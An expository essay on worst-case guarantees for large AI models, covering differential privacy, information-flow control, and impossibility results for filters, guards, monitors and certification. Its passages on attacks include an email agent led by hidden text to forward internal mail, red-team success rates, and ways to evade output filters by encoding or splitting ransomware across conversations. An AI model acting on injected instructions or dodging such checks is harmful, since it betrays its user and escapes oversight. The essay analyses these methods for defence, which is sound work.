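# Differential privacy and information-flow guarantees as worst-case properties of large AI models

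## What a worst-case guarantee is and what it can be about

Differential privacy and information-flow control are two methods from computer security that limit how one piece of information can affect a system's behaviour. Differential privacy keeps any single person's record from noticeably changing the result of a computation over many records. Information-flow control labels data by where it came from or how secret it is, and blocks actions that the labels do not permit. Both come with proofs that hold against every adversary that fits their assumptions. Researchers now apply both to large AI models, which seems to contradict a common view in AI safety that nobody can give a worst-case guarantee for an open-ended AI model. Some authors support this view with impossibility theorems. Whether the two methods contradict it depends on what their proofs establish, and about which object.

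### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. A training program sets the weights by running the model over a large body of text, the training data, and adjusting them so that the tokens that actually come next become more probable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training data. A hospital or a company can train a finished model further on its own records. The prompt is the text that the model receives in use, including the user's question, any standing instructions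 and any accompanying documents.

An agent is a language model that ordinary software has connected to tools. The model produces only text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format, for instance to search a mailbox or send a message. The software recognises the request, carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

Two systems show what can go wrong, one of them a model trained on clinic records. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained an open nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices. They then prompted it with roughly the information in an appointment reminder, namely a patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice. In 95.9% of the outputs, the model reproduced at least one stretch of 30 or more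 tokens from that patient's notes. The researchers had left names in the notes and chosen only patients with a sensitive diagnosis, so the result shows that such leakage can happen, not how common it is. Removing names beforehand would help only partly. *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, a study of models for radiology reports, points out that device identifiers, medication names and revealing patterns can remain.

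The other system is an agent that reads its user's email and can send email. Its characteristic danger is prompt injection, in which text the model reads redirects it against its user's wishes. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends a message with hidden text asking the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to some address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked. Criminals have started trying this. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

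### Averages, failed attacks and proofs

Computer scientists distinguish how a system behaves on typical inputs from how it behaves on the worst input. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes about n log n steps on most lists of n items but about n² on the worst orderings. Programmers use it anyway because those orderings are rare and only slow the program down. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) discusses this example and argues that the same tolerance would be a mistake for highly capable AI, where a single failure could be catastrophic. Even when the stakes are much lower, programmers can't rely on bad orderings being rare if an adversary can construct them.

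Averages also hide who is harmed. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models that predict how a patient's history continues, warns that aggregate privacy scores may conceal leakage concentrated in a few patients. For example, a clinic's model that leaks everything about ten patients and nothing about the other 9,990 leaks very little on average. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) criticizes AI evaluation in general for mostly reporting average performance, even where rare, severe failures matter most.

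Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 show how much a measured success rate depends on the attacker. On a fixed collection of prompt injections, which the testing company Gray Swan assembled from public competitions, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Gray Swan also tested the model on 40 coding scenarios, using an attacking program it had trained against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts at each scenario and no safeguards specific to prompt injection, the program succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. Anthropic calls this second test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the target so well or get so many tries, but it also warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a "false sense of security". Each result describes only one attacker and one set of tasks. Even a 0.1% rate adds up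 over many targets. If it carried over to ordinary inboxes, an attacker who wrote to ten thousand of them could expect about ten successes.

In February 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an agent an email address, posted it on the forum Hacker News and invited people to make the agent reveal a secret file. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days and no leak, although the only defence he describes was about fifteen lines of instructions in the prompt. This is evidence that a capable model resists crude attacks, but weaker evidence that it resists good ones. Most attempts were single messages, and Irarrázaval thought that a patient attacker with twenty back-and-forth emails would be more dangerous. The volume of email was also unusual for an inbox, and at around the 500th message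 the agent noted that it suggested a coordinated security exercise. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, written when the count had reached 6,000, the software developer Willison (2026) was impressed by the result but still advised against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because the failed attempts provide "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker.

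Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, a lecture on guarantees in machine learning, argues more generally that a tester who relies on failed attacks assumes that no better attacker exists. More testing does not remove the problem, because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens.

A worst-case guarantee is a proved statement that holds for every input and every adversary allowed by the stated assumptions. A proof can cover cases that nobody could list because it reasons about how a mechanism works. Randomised response, an old survey technique that Szyller uses as an illustration, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a survey asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according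 to the second coin. A person whose true answer is yes then says "yes" with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4,

and a person whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 1/4. Hearing a "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by three, and by no more than three, whoever is listening, however clever they are and whatever they already knew. The survey still works for the group. If a share p of the people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, and the researcher can solve for p.

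Because this conclusion is about probabilities, Szyller places differential privacy, which generalises the trick, between properties that people have only tested and properties that hold outright. But the bound on the probabilities is a proven theorem, not an estimate from a sample of eavesdroppers.

### What a guarantee has to name

Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, has a standard form for such claims. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be checked, and outputs yes or no. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that writing down the environment separately makes the assumptions explicit. In security, the most important part of the environment is the adversary. A guarantee must therefore name a system, a property, an adversary and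 the remaining assumptions for readers to know what it claims.

In the clinic example, the system is the program that trains the model. The property is that adding or removing one patient's notes barely changes the probability of any result. The adversary may ask the model anything, have a copy of the weights, and know everything about every other patient. The assumptions are that the program adds the randomness it is supposed to, that nobody can predict the random numbers, and that the notes do not leak by another route. The guarantee therefore does not cover a thief copying the notes from the clinic's server.

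For the email agent, the system might be the software that decides which requests to carry out. The property is that a stranger's message cannot cause an email to go out. The adversary can write any message. The assumptions are that the software has no bugs, that it labels strangers' messages correctly, and that every outgoing email passes through it.

Most of the practical argument is about these lists. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contrasts testing, which checks particular scenarios, with verification, which covers every case within a mathematical model of the system, and adds that the result is only as good as that model. Public claims are often looser. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, finished guidelines to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy. The guidelines give the example of a vendor who promises that re-identifying a person in a database will be impossible.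 That promise doesn't specify the adversary, the assumptions or the strength of the protection.

### The model, its training and the software around it

Claims about "the safety of a model" run together three different objects.

A guarantee can be about a finished model, with its weights fixed. For example, a proof might show that no small change to the pixels of a given photograph will change the label an image classifier assigns to it. The proof must account for the weights themselves, and it gets harder as their number grows. Szyller reports that formal verification of this kind scales poorly and that, for anything complex, it can still cover only tiny changes.

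A guarantee can instead be about the procedure that trained the model, as the clinic's privacy guarantee is. The proof shows that no patient can contribute much to any step of the training program. It does not require interpreting the resulting weights, so it applies equally to a model with a million weights or a trillion. However, nobody can confirm the guarantee by inspecting the finished model alone, because it concerns how likely the procedure was to produce this model rather than another. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) treats differential privacy as formal protection against the influence of individual training records, and output filters and safety fine-tuning as supplementary controls. A filter may block a known kind of disclosure, but the memorised text stays in the weights, and repeated or adaptive questions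 may still extract it.

Finally, a guarantee can be about the ordinary software around the model. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues note that language models are becoming components of larger programs, where poisoned data from one component can compromise the whole. They describe tracking the flow of information across the whole system as a promising response. This is attractive because any input token can influence any output token, as DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a Columbia University project on agent security, points out. A cautious proof therefore has to allow for a model that writes anything at all after reading a hostile email, but the surrounding software can still block actions based on that output.

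Placing a safeguard outside the model does not by itself provide a guarantee. Anthropic also runs detectors that inspect incoming material for injected instructions. In the coding test, these detectors reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 31 to 18 out of 40. This reduction is useful, but it is a measured result rather than a guarantee. A fixed rule that blocks every outgoing message once a stranger's text has entered the prompt is cruder, but one can prove properties of it.

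### Influence and content

The clinic's guarantee and the email agent's are both influence properties, which limit how much a system's output can change when a specified input is changed or removed. To check an influence property, one compares two runs of the system, with and without the input. Differential privacy limits how much the output probabilities can differ between the runs, while noninterference, the property behind information-flow control, requires that a given observer see no difference. A content property instead concerns what an output says, means or brings about.

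For the clinic model, the influence property is that one patient's notes barely change the probability of any output. A content property for the same model is that it never reveals a patient's diagnosis. A model can have the first property without the second. For example, if a patient takes a drug that doctors mostly prescribe for one illness, a model that has never seen her notes can still reveal her diagnosis by guessing it from the drug.

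Ronaghi and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two. They compared patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not, and scored how well the model's outputs told people with a sensitive diagnosis from people without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given public details, a name and a partial list of medicines, with the obvious giveaways removed, the model averaged 0.593 for patients in the training data, and being in the data accounted for only 0.024 of that. Most of what little the model recovered came from general patterns. With the appointment details the score rose to 0.739 and the gap between the two groups to 0.223. Differential privacy limits the kind of influence that produces such a gap. It leaves alone whatever the model can infer about a patient from everyone else's records. (The experiment measures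 averages over groups of patients, so even a gap of zero would not have proved the influence property.)

For the email agent, the influence property is that changing the text of a stranger's message cannot change which emails the agent sends. A content property is that every email the agent sends is one its user would approve of. Software that enforces the influence property must track where each piece of text came from, while enforcing the content property requires judging what the email means, what the user wants and perhaps what will happen once somebody reads it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, argues that many desirable safety requirements need a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave. Influence properties are easier to prove in large part because comparing two runs of a program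 needs no such description.

Some very bad systems also satisfy these guarantees. A clinic model that ignores its training data and prints random words protects every patient's privacy perfectly. An email agent that sends the payroll to a competitor regardless of what is in the inbox satisfies a guarantee that strangers' messages don't influence what it sends. The guarantee also allows more ordinary failures. The agent may misread its own user's request, or a hostile email may corrupt the summary that the user reads, because the guarantee covers only what the agent sends. Sometimes the protection itself makes the output worse. Randomised response, for example, deliberately makes a quarter of the answers false. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the NIST guidelines, explains that protecting small groups may take more noise because they stand out more in data. Patients with the rarest conditions may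 therefore get the least accurate results.

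## The argument that open-ended models admit no worst-case guarantee

An open-ended model accepts any text and can write almost any text in reply. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes one of the broadest versions of the claim that nobody can prove such a model safe. It argues that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a sufficiently general AI if the algorithm must never make a mistake, must recognise every safe system and must finish in a reasonable time.

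The argument rests on four premises. First, anyone can send a language model any text, so the possible inputs are unlimited. Second, the safety properties that matter are semantic, meaning they concern what a system does rather than how its code or weights look. Third, a checker has to be right about every system a developer might submit, including those nobody has built yet. Fourth, harm happens in the world, which nobody can describe completely in mathematics. If these premises hold, computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, rules out a perfect checker of what programs do, and even a perfect proof about a program would not establish what happens once the program acts.

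### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could do this. It could be built into a second program that takes the text of any program, predicts whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, so the checker is wrong either way.

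H. G. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this from stopping to nearly everything else that programs do. For any program Q, one can write a new program that first runs Q with no visible effects and then, if Q stops, emails the company's payroll to a competitor. The new program sends the payroll if and only if Q stops. A checker that could determine whether any given program ever sends the payroll could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

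The theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide whether every program has such a property. The trick with Q always works because a program that does nothing either has the property or lacks it, and the programmer can choose a second step for which the opposite is true. Rice wrote about the results that programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates the theorem for the actions that programs take, since a program can do harm without returning a result.

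The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita's example is whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. The theorem also does not apply to whether a program sends the payroll within its first million steps, because a checker can run the program that long and watch. Finally, it does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Amer and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers proved correct.

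Most importantly for safety, Rice's theorem rules out only exact checkers, which are both sound (they never approve a bad program) and complete (they approve every good one). A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. A better one approves programs simple enough to analyse and rejects the rest, including many harmless ones. The theorem implies that every sound checker rejects some good programs or fails to give an answer, but it doesn't imply that the programs people need are among those rejected.

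Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle somebody could check all their possible states. In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by building AI only from machines that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that this would allow someone to verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but objects that a general AI might rewrite itself, and that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether it will still be safe after the next change. He also cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly those logical statements that are true of every finite structure. Both results again concern procedures that must work in all cases, so a programmer may still be able to prove one statement about every version that a system could become, for example that all of them send email through the same unchangeable gate. Gumbau Mezquita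 reasonably regards such containment as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness, but it can still provide a guarantee.

### Filters on what a model writes

Developers often place a filter between a language model and its users. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters that judge the meaning of a text. Glukhov and colleagues call this kind of filtering semantic censorship. Language models write programs, and a filter that blocked all malicious programs and no others would have to decide what every program does, which the theorem rules out. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs, outputs and memories are bounded, so the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems. They regard it as a sign that such filtering is difficult in practice, and cite the long struggle to detect viruses and other malware.

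For bounded texts, Glukhov and colleagues prove a different result: a filter that looks only at the output must either permit everything or block everything if the model can follow a user's instructions to encode its answer and the filter cannot know which codes the user can read. Any innocent-looking text might then be an encoded forbidden text. This result relies on no unproved mathematical assumptions, but it does require a model that encodes text reliably, and they note that models make mistakes at such tasks unless they have tools to help. It also requires a strict definition of what to forbid, under which a text is forbidden whenever its recipient can decode it into something forbidden. Whether a text is forbidden then depends on what its reader knows, which cannot be determined by inspecting the text.

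Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that works against a filter that makes no mistakes. A user can ask for the parts of a ransomware program in separate conversations, where each part is harmless on its own, and then put them together. The forbidden program never appears in any output, so a guarantee about single outputs does not cover what a person can do with several of them.

Amer and colleagues give the most exact account of when a perfect filter exists. They consider a model that can produce every finite text, given a suitable prompt and random choices. A policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a guard is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always returns a decision on whether to block the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Their central theorem is that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is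 decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it.

If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it. Conversely, an exact guard yields an algorithm for deciding whether the policy forbids a given text. The algorithm tries all prompts and random choices in turn until the model produces the text, then checks whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every text.

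For an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the policy would be decidable. By the same reasoning, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted texts. A guard that makes random choices is still wrong at least half the time on some text.

Whether a perfect guard exists therefore depends on the policy:

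- A ban on listed phrases is decidable, and a simple program enforces it exactly.
- A policy that forbids every false statement of ordinary arithmetic and no true one is undecidable, as a consequence of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If the statements involve only addition, the policy becomes decidable.
- A policy that forbids programs according to what they do is undecidable, by Rice's theorem. It becomes decidable if every program that the model writes is certain to stop within a number of steps that a checker can calculate from its text.
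- A policy that forbids messages according to what they lead the reader to do is undecidable if the reader carries out any instructions perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. No person is such a reader, and Amer and colleagues stress that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

This argument assumes that outputs can be arbitrarily long. Real models limit output length, which makes the set of forbidden outputs finite, so a table listing all of them would in principle be an exact guard. Such a table would be impractically long, and no algorithm can construct the right table for every length limit. But the theorem does not show that a good guard for a particular bounded system is impossible, or even that it would require a lot of computation.

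The theorem also concerns how many errors a guard makes, without measuring how often they occur. For any fixed pattern of use, a sound guard can block permitted outputs arbitrarily rarely by passing a long enough finite list of harmless texts and blocking everything else. But an attacker looks for outputs the guard gets wrong. If one use in a thousand comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs at least a million dollars, the expected loss is at least $500 per use, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary outputs. Amer and colleagues therefore reject general promises of perfect guardrails but not guardrails themselves, and they say explicitly that some policies can be enforced exactly.

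### Monitors that watch actions

A guard has to judge a program before it runs, while a monitor watches the program as it runs and can stop it before each action. Some problems that are impossible for a guard are therefore easy for a monitor. For example, no guard can determine from the text of every program whether it will ever email an outside address, but a monitor can let the program run and stop it when it is about to send such an email. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind is exact, meaning that it prevents every forbidden action and never stops a program that has not attempted one.

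The proof holds only if someone lists the forbidden actions in advance and the monitor can observe every action and stop any of them. A monitor that checks only email, for example, would miss a leak if the agent loaded a web page whose address contained the secret.

The impossibility returns when a policy depends on the meaning of what the program delivers. Software around an email agent can exactly enforce "no email to outside addresses", but not "no email containing a program that would do damage", because it would have to determine what each attached program does before sending the email. Amer and colleagues conclude that, where exact enforcement matters, controlling an agent's actions at the boundary of the system is more promising than judging the text that requests them.

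### Certifying a whole model

A developer might instead hope to check a model once, before release. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers procedures for certifying that a system is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as people intend, over all its possible inputs. She argues that such a procedure can have any two of three qualities, soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A tractable procedure finishes in polynomial time, so doubling the size of the model multiplies the running time by at most a fixed factor.

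Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. She calls the classifier aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so the threshold must be 0.05 or lower. A classifier with threshold 0.04 is aligned and one with threshold 0.06 is not, yet they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries no number in that interval cannot tell them apart, and must either certify both, which makes the test unsound, or reject both, which makes it incomplete.

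More tests narrow the gap but don't close it, because a tester who tries n inputs always leaves an untested interval at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned classifiers lies in the middle of that interval, a sound tester must reject aligned classifiers whose thresholds cover a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. For example, if the tester tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 and the boundary is at 0.05, the tester must reject every aligned classifier with a threshold above zero.

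The example also shows that the lower bound depends on what the tester may do. It holds only if the boundary is placed after the tester has chosen the inputs. If the tester knows that the boundary is 0.05, the single input 0.05 distinguishes a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. A tester who can read the threshold in the program needs no inputs. Agarwal states her theorem for any tractable procedure, but the proof covers only procedures that learn about a system by querying it. Her argument is a good one against certifying a language model from its answers to a finite set of prompts, since two models can agree on all of those prompts and differ elsewhere. It does not rule out a proof that uses the weights, the training program or the surrounding software.

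For procedures that do examine the weights, Agarwal considers how hard the computation is. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no tractable procedure gets every case right unless P equals NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure gets every case right, however long it runs. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because their context and numerical precision are limited. The NP-completeness result is therefore the relevant one for them, and it concerns the hardest networks in a class. A particular network may be easy to check, especially if its developers designed it to be.

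Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units to keep its output at or above 0.5 for all inputs in a square. She used a sound method to calculate guaranteed limits on the output. The method certified a smaller square covering 49% of the area but not one covering 64%, and for the whole square it could guarantee only that the output was above 0.0002. This illustrates how sound methods lose precision as the region grows. However, it is weak evidence for the theorem because the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the method may have been right not to certify the whole square because the property was false there.

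### Results that rest on unproved assumptions

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

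Cryptographers rely on still stronger assumptions, such as that certain puzzles are easy to create and hard to solve. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses such assumptions to prove limits on filters that have to work quickly. For some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. In some settings, no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, even with more computing time than the model. These results matter because they apply even without unlimited text, when a perfect filter may exist in principle but be too slow to use.

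Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot achieve safety with filters that have no access to a model's internals. They prove only that some models defeat all such filters, and they acknowledge that these models may behave in contrived ways. The theorems mean that nobody can guarantee an efficient filter that works for every model, but they do not show that any particular deployed model is one of those that defeat them all.

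The results differ in what they cover and in what they assume:

| Result | What is impossible | Texts or inputs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem, and its use by Glukhov and colleagues | Deciding exactly what every program does | Unbounded | None unproved |
| Glukhov and colleagues on coded text | Filtering by meaning without blocking everything or nothing | Bounded | The model encodes reliably, and the filter does not know the code |
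| Amer and colleagues | An exact guard for an undecidable policy | Unbounded | The model can produce every text |
| Agarwal on queries | Sound and complete certification from finitely many answers | Infinitely many | The verifier sees only answers |
| Agarwal on computation | Fast and exact checking of every network in a class | Bounded | P differs from NP |
| Ball and colleagues | Fast filters that work for every model | Bounded or unbounded | Cryptographic puzzles are hard |

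Faster algorithms would not necessarily undermine these results. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the claim that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, describes such a claim as a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. An algorithm can be faster than exponential without being polynomial, so refuting the hypothesis would not settle P versus NP or affect results that assume only P ≠ NP. Rice's theorem depends on neither conjecture. It rules out algorithms regardless of how long they run, so a faster algorithm cannot weaken it.

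### Proofs about the physical world

A separate objection would hold even if computers could check every program perfectly. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols with fully specified rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. He is criticising the research programme of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which a verifier checks an AI system's outputs against a safety specification and a world model. Dickson's example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers could verify that the program was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

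Even with perfect rules, a proof about the world would need accurate data on the world's initial state. Dickson therefore expects no proof that a DNA synthesis machine is safe, that a drone will never hurt anyone or that a chatbot will never misinform. The argument is not a theorem and depends on the state of science, so better models could weaken it. It also does not apply to proofs about the software itself.

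Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a useful model can be incomplete as long as it is sound. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. To screen a new virus, she suggests, it would be enough to check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, and to forbid the virus if so, without simulating a whole human body. This would also forbid some useful gene therapies, since sound but incomplete checks usually reject some safe cases. Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that the programme does not require a zero failure rate, because a specification can instead limit the probability of harm.

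In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal, calls it "risible" to claim that cautious models of this sort can be both sound and informative enough to use, and asks for a working demonstration. The disagreement is about whether anyone can build such models for important cases, and examples would settle it better than further argument.

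The two sides disagree less about open-ended models than they seem to. Ammann doubts that the approach can produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She considers the approach better suited to well-understood problems such as managing an electrical grid. She also agrees that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about, and explains that the programme instead seeks guarantees about the formal model of the world.

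Steve Omohundro, another co-author, describes in the same discussion how a guarantee can avoid the hardest scientific questions. His DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. A simple program can check exactly whether a sequence is on the list, because it only has to compare symbols. Biologists must still judge whether the listed sequences are harmless, and the guarantee does not cover their mistakes. The guarantee also requires assumptions about the hardware, since an attacker who can rewire the machine can bypass the check.

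### The general claim

Conclusions in this field sometimes go further than their proofs. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes from a version of Gödel's theorem that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. The proof constructs a true statement that a given checker cannot prove, namely that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than a certain length. A filter that cannot prove this about a prompt can still recognise that the prompt is forbidden. For example, a filter can exactly enforce a policy that bans every prompt containing a particular word.

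The common view that nobody can give a worst-case guarantee for an open-ended model is stronger than any of the theorems. They rule out checkers that are exact for every program, every text or every model in some class, or filters that are fast for every model. The common view also rules out a proof about one carefully designed system, so a single such proof would refute it. More precisely, the view concerns systems that train or run an open-ended AI model, and safety properties that depend on what a system does and that some of these systems have and others lack. It holds that no such system can be proved to have any such property for every input and every adversary allowed by the stated assumptions.

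## Differential privacy: the definition and how training enforces it

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. A clinic that trained a model on its patients' notes would meet this standard only if nobody could learn anything new about anyone from the model.

Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can prevent people from using it to learn things about a person that they couldn't have learned otherwise. Her example is a database that publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Suppose exact height is sensitive, and someone has heard that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They learn little from the remark alone, but with the database they can work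 out her height. This is true even if Gross isn't in the database.

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives the general proof, which shows how to construct such a remark for almost any secret. Suppose a clinic is about to announce whether more than half of its patients have high blood pressure, and nobody can predict the answer better than a coin flip. Someone who has seen the data tells a friend either "she has diabetes if the clinic announces yes, and otherwise not" or "she has diabetes if the clinic announces no, and otherwise not", whichever is true. The friend learns nothing from this until the announcement, because both versions are equally likely whether or not she has diabetes. The announcement then reveals whether she does. Longer secrets need more announcements. Adding noise does not prevent the attack as long as the announcements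 stay close to the truth, because the remark can include enough information to correct the errors.

Encryption meets a very similar standard, since an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about a message from its encrypted form. A key can't protect a database in the same way, because any legitimate user may also be the adversary. Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They concede that their adversary is arguably contrived, but everyday versions are easy to find. The blog post *cynthia dwork and a brilliant idea* (2015) gives the hypothetical example of an official who mentions that a man gave a charity twice the average donation. Charities often publish their total receipts and number of donors, so anyone can calculate what he gave.

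Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, illustrates the alternative with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen even if she had not taken part, so her participation did not cause the harm. Preventing it would have meant suppressing a finding that was the purpose of the study and may also persuade Mary to stop smoking. Differential privacy therefore gives up Dalenius's demand and limits the effect of taking part, so that any consequence of the study for Mary is almost equally likely whether or not she joins.

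### The definition

Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset, makes some random choices and returns an output, such as the weights of a model. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if one of them has a single extra record and they are otherwise identical. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

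- **Pr** is the probability over M's own random choices. The datasets are fixed, so the definition assumes nothing about where the data come from or which datasets are typical.
- **S** can be any outcome that somebody might care about, for instance all the weights with which the model answers a patient's name with her diagnosis.
- **ε** (epsilon) limits how much the extra record can multiply the probability of an outcome. The number e is about 2.718, so ε = 0.1 allows an increase of about 10%, and ε = 2 allows a factor of 7.4.
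- **δ** (delta) is a small extra allowance, which lets the limit on the factor fail for rare outcomes.

The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped, so it limits how much less likely the extra record can make an outcome, as well as how much more likely. If ε and δ are both zero, the output cannot depend on the data.

To apply the definition, a developer must first choose the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. For the clinic, this could be a single note or all of a patient's notes. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide to private machine learning, warns that definitions of neighbouring datasets also vary. In some, neighbours differ by the replacement of one record instead of its addition or removal, which makes the guarantee roughly twice as strong for the same ε.

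The choice of δ matters because a procedure that publishes each patient's complete notes with probability δ, and does nothing else, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 27,000 patients and δ = 1/1,000, it would expose the notes of 27 patients on average. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend a δ far below one divided by the number of records. They add that the common methods, which use normally distributed noise, do not fail this catastrophically. When such a method exceeds its stated ε, a somewhat larger ε still holds with a smaller δ.

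When δ = 0, an output that is impossible for one dataset must also be impossible for every neighbouring dataset. Any dataset can be turned into any other by adding and removing records one at a time, so the output must be impossible for all of them. A procedure that makes no random choices can therefore satisfy the definition only if it gives the same output for every dataset.

### Randomised response and the price of noise

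The definition applies to the coin-flipping survey if we treat one person's true answer as the whole dataset. Changing it from no to yes raises the probability of hearing "yes" from 1/4 to 3/4, a factor of 3, and lowers the probability of hearing "no" by the same factor. Since 3 ≈ e^1.1, the survey is differentially private with ε ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0.

Stronger privacy requires more false answers. For a given ε, each respondent should tell the truth with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). At ε = 0.1, this is 52.5%. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error of the estimated share is about 0.9 percentage points in the original survey and about 10 percentage points at ε = 0.1.

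A trusted organisation that collects the true answers can publish a much more accurate count, because it has to add noise only once, to the total. Suppose it draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. One person changes the count by at most 1, which shifts the distribution by at most one unit, so the density at any published number changes by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the standard error is about 14 people, or 0.14 percentage points for 10,000 respondents. The respondents now have to trust the organisation with their true answers.

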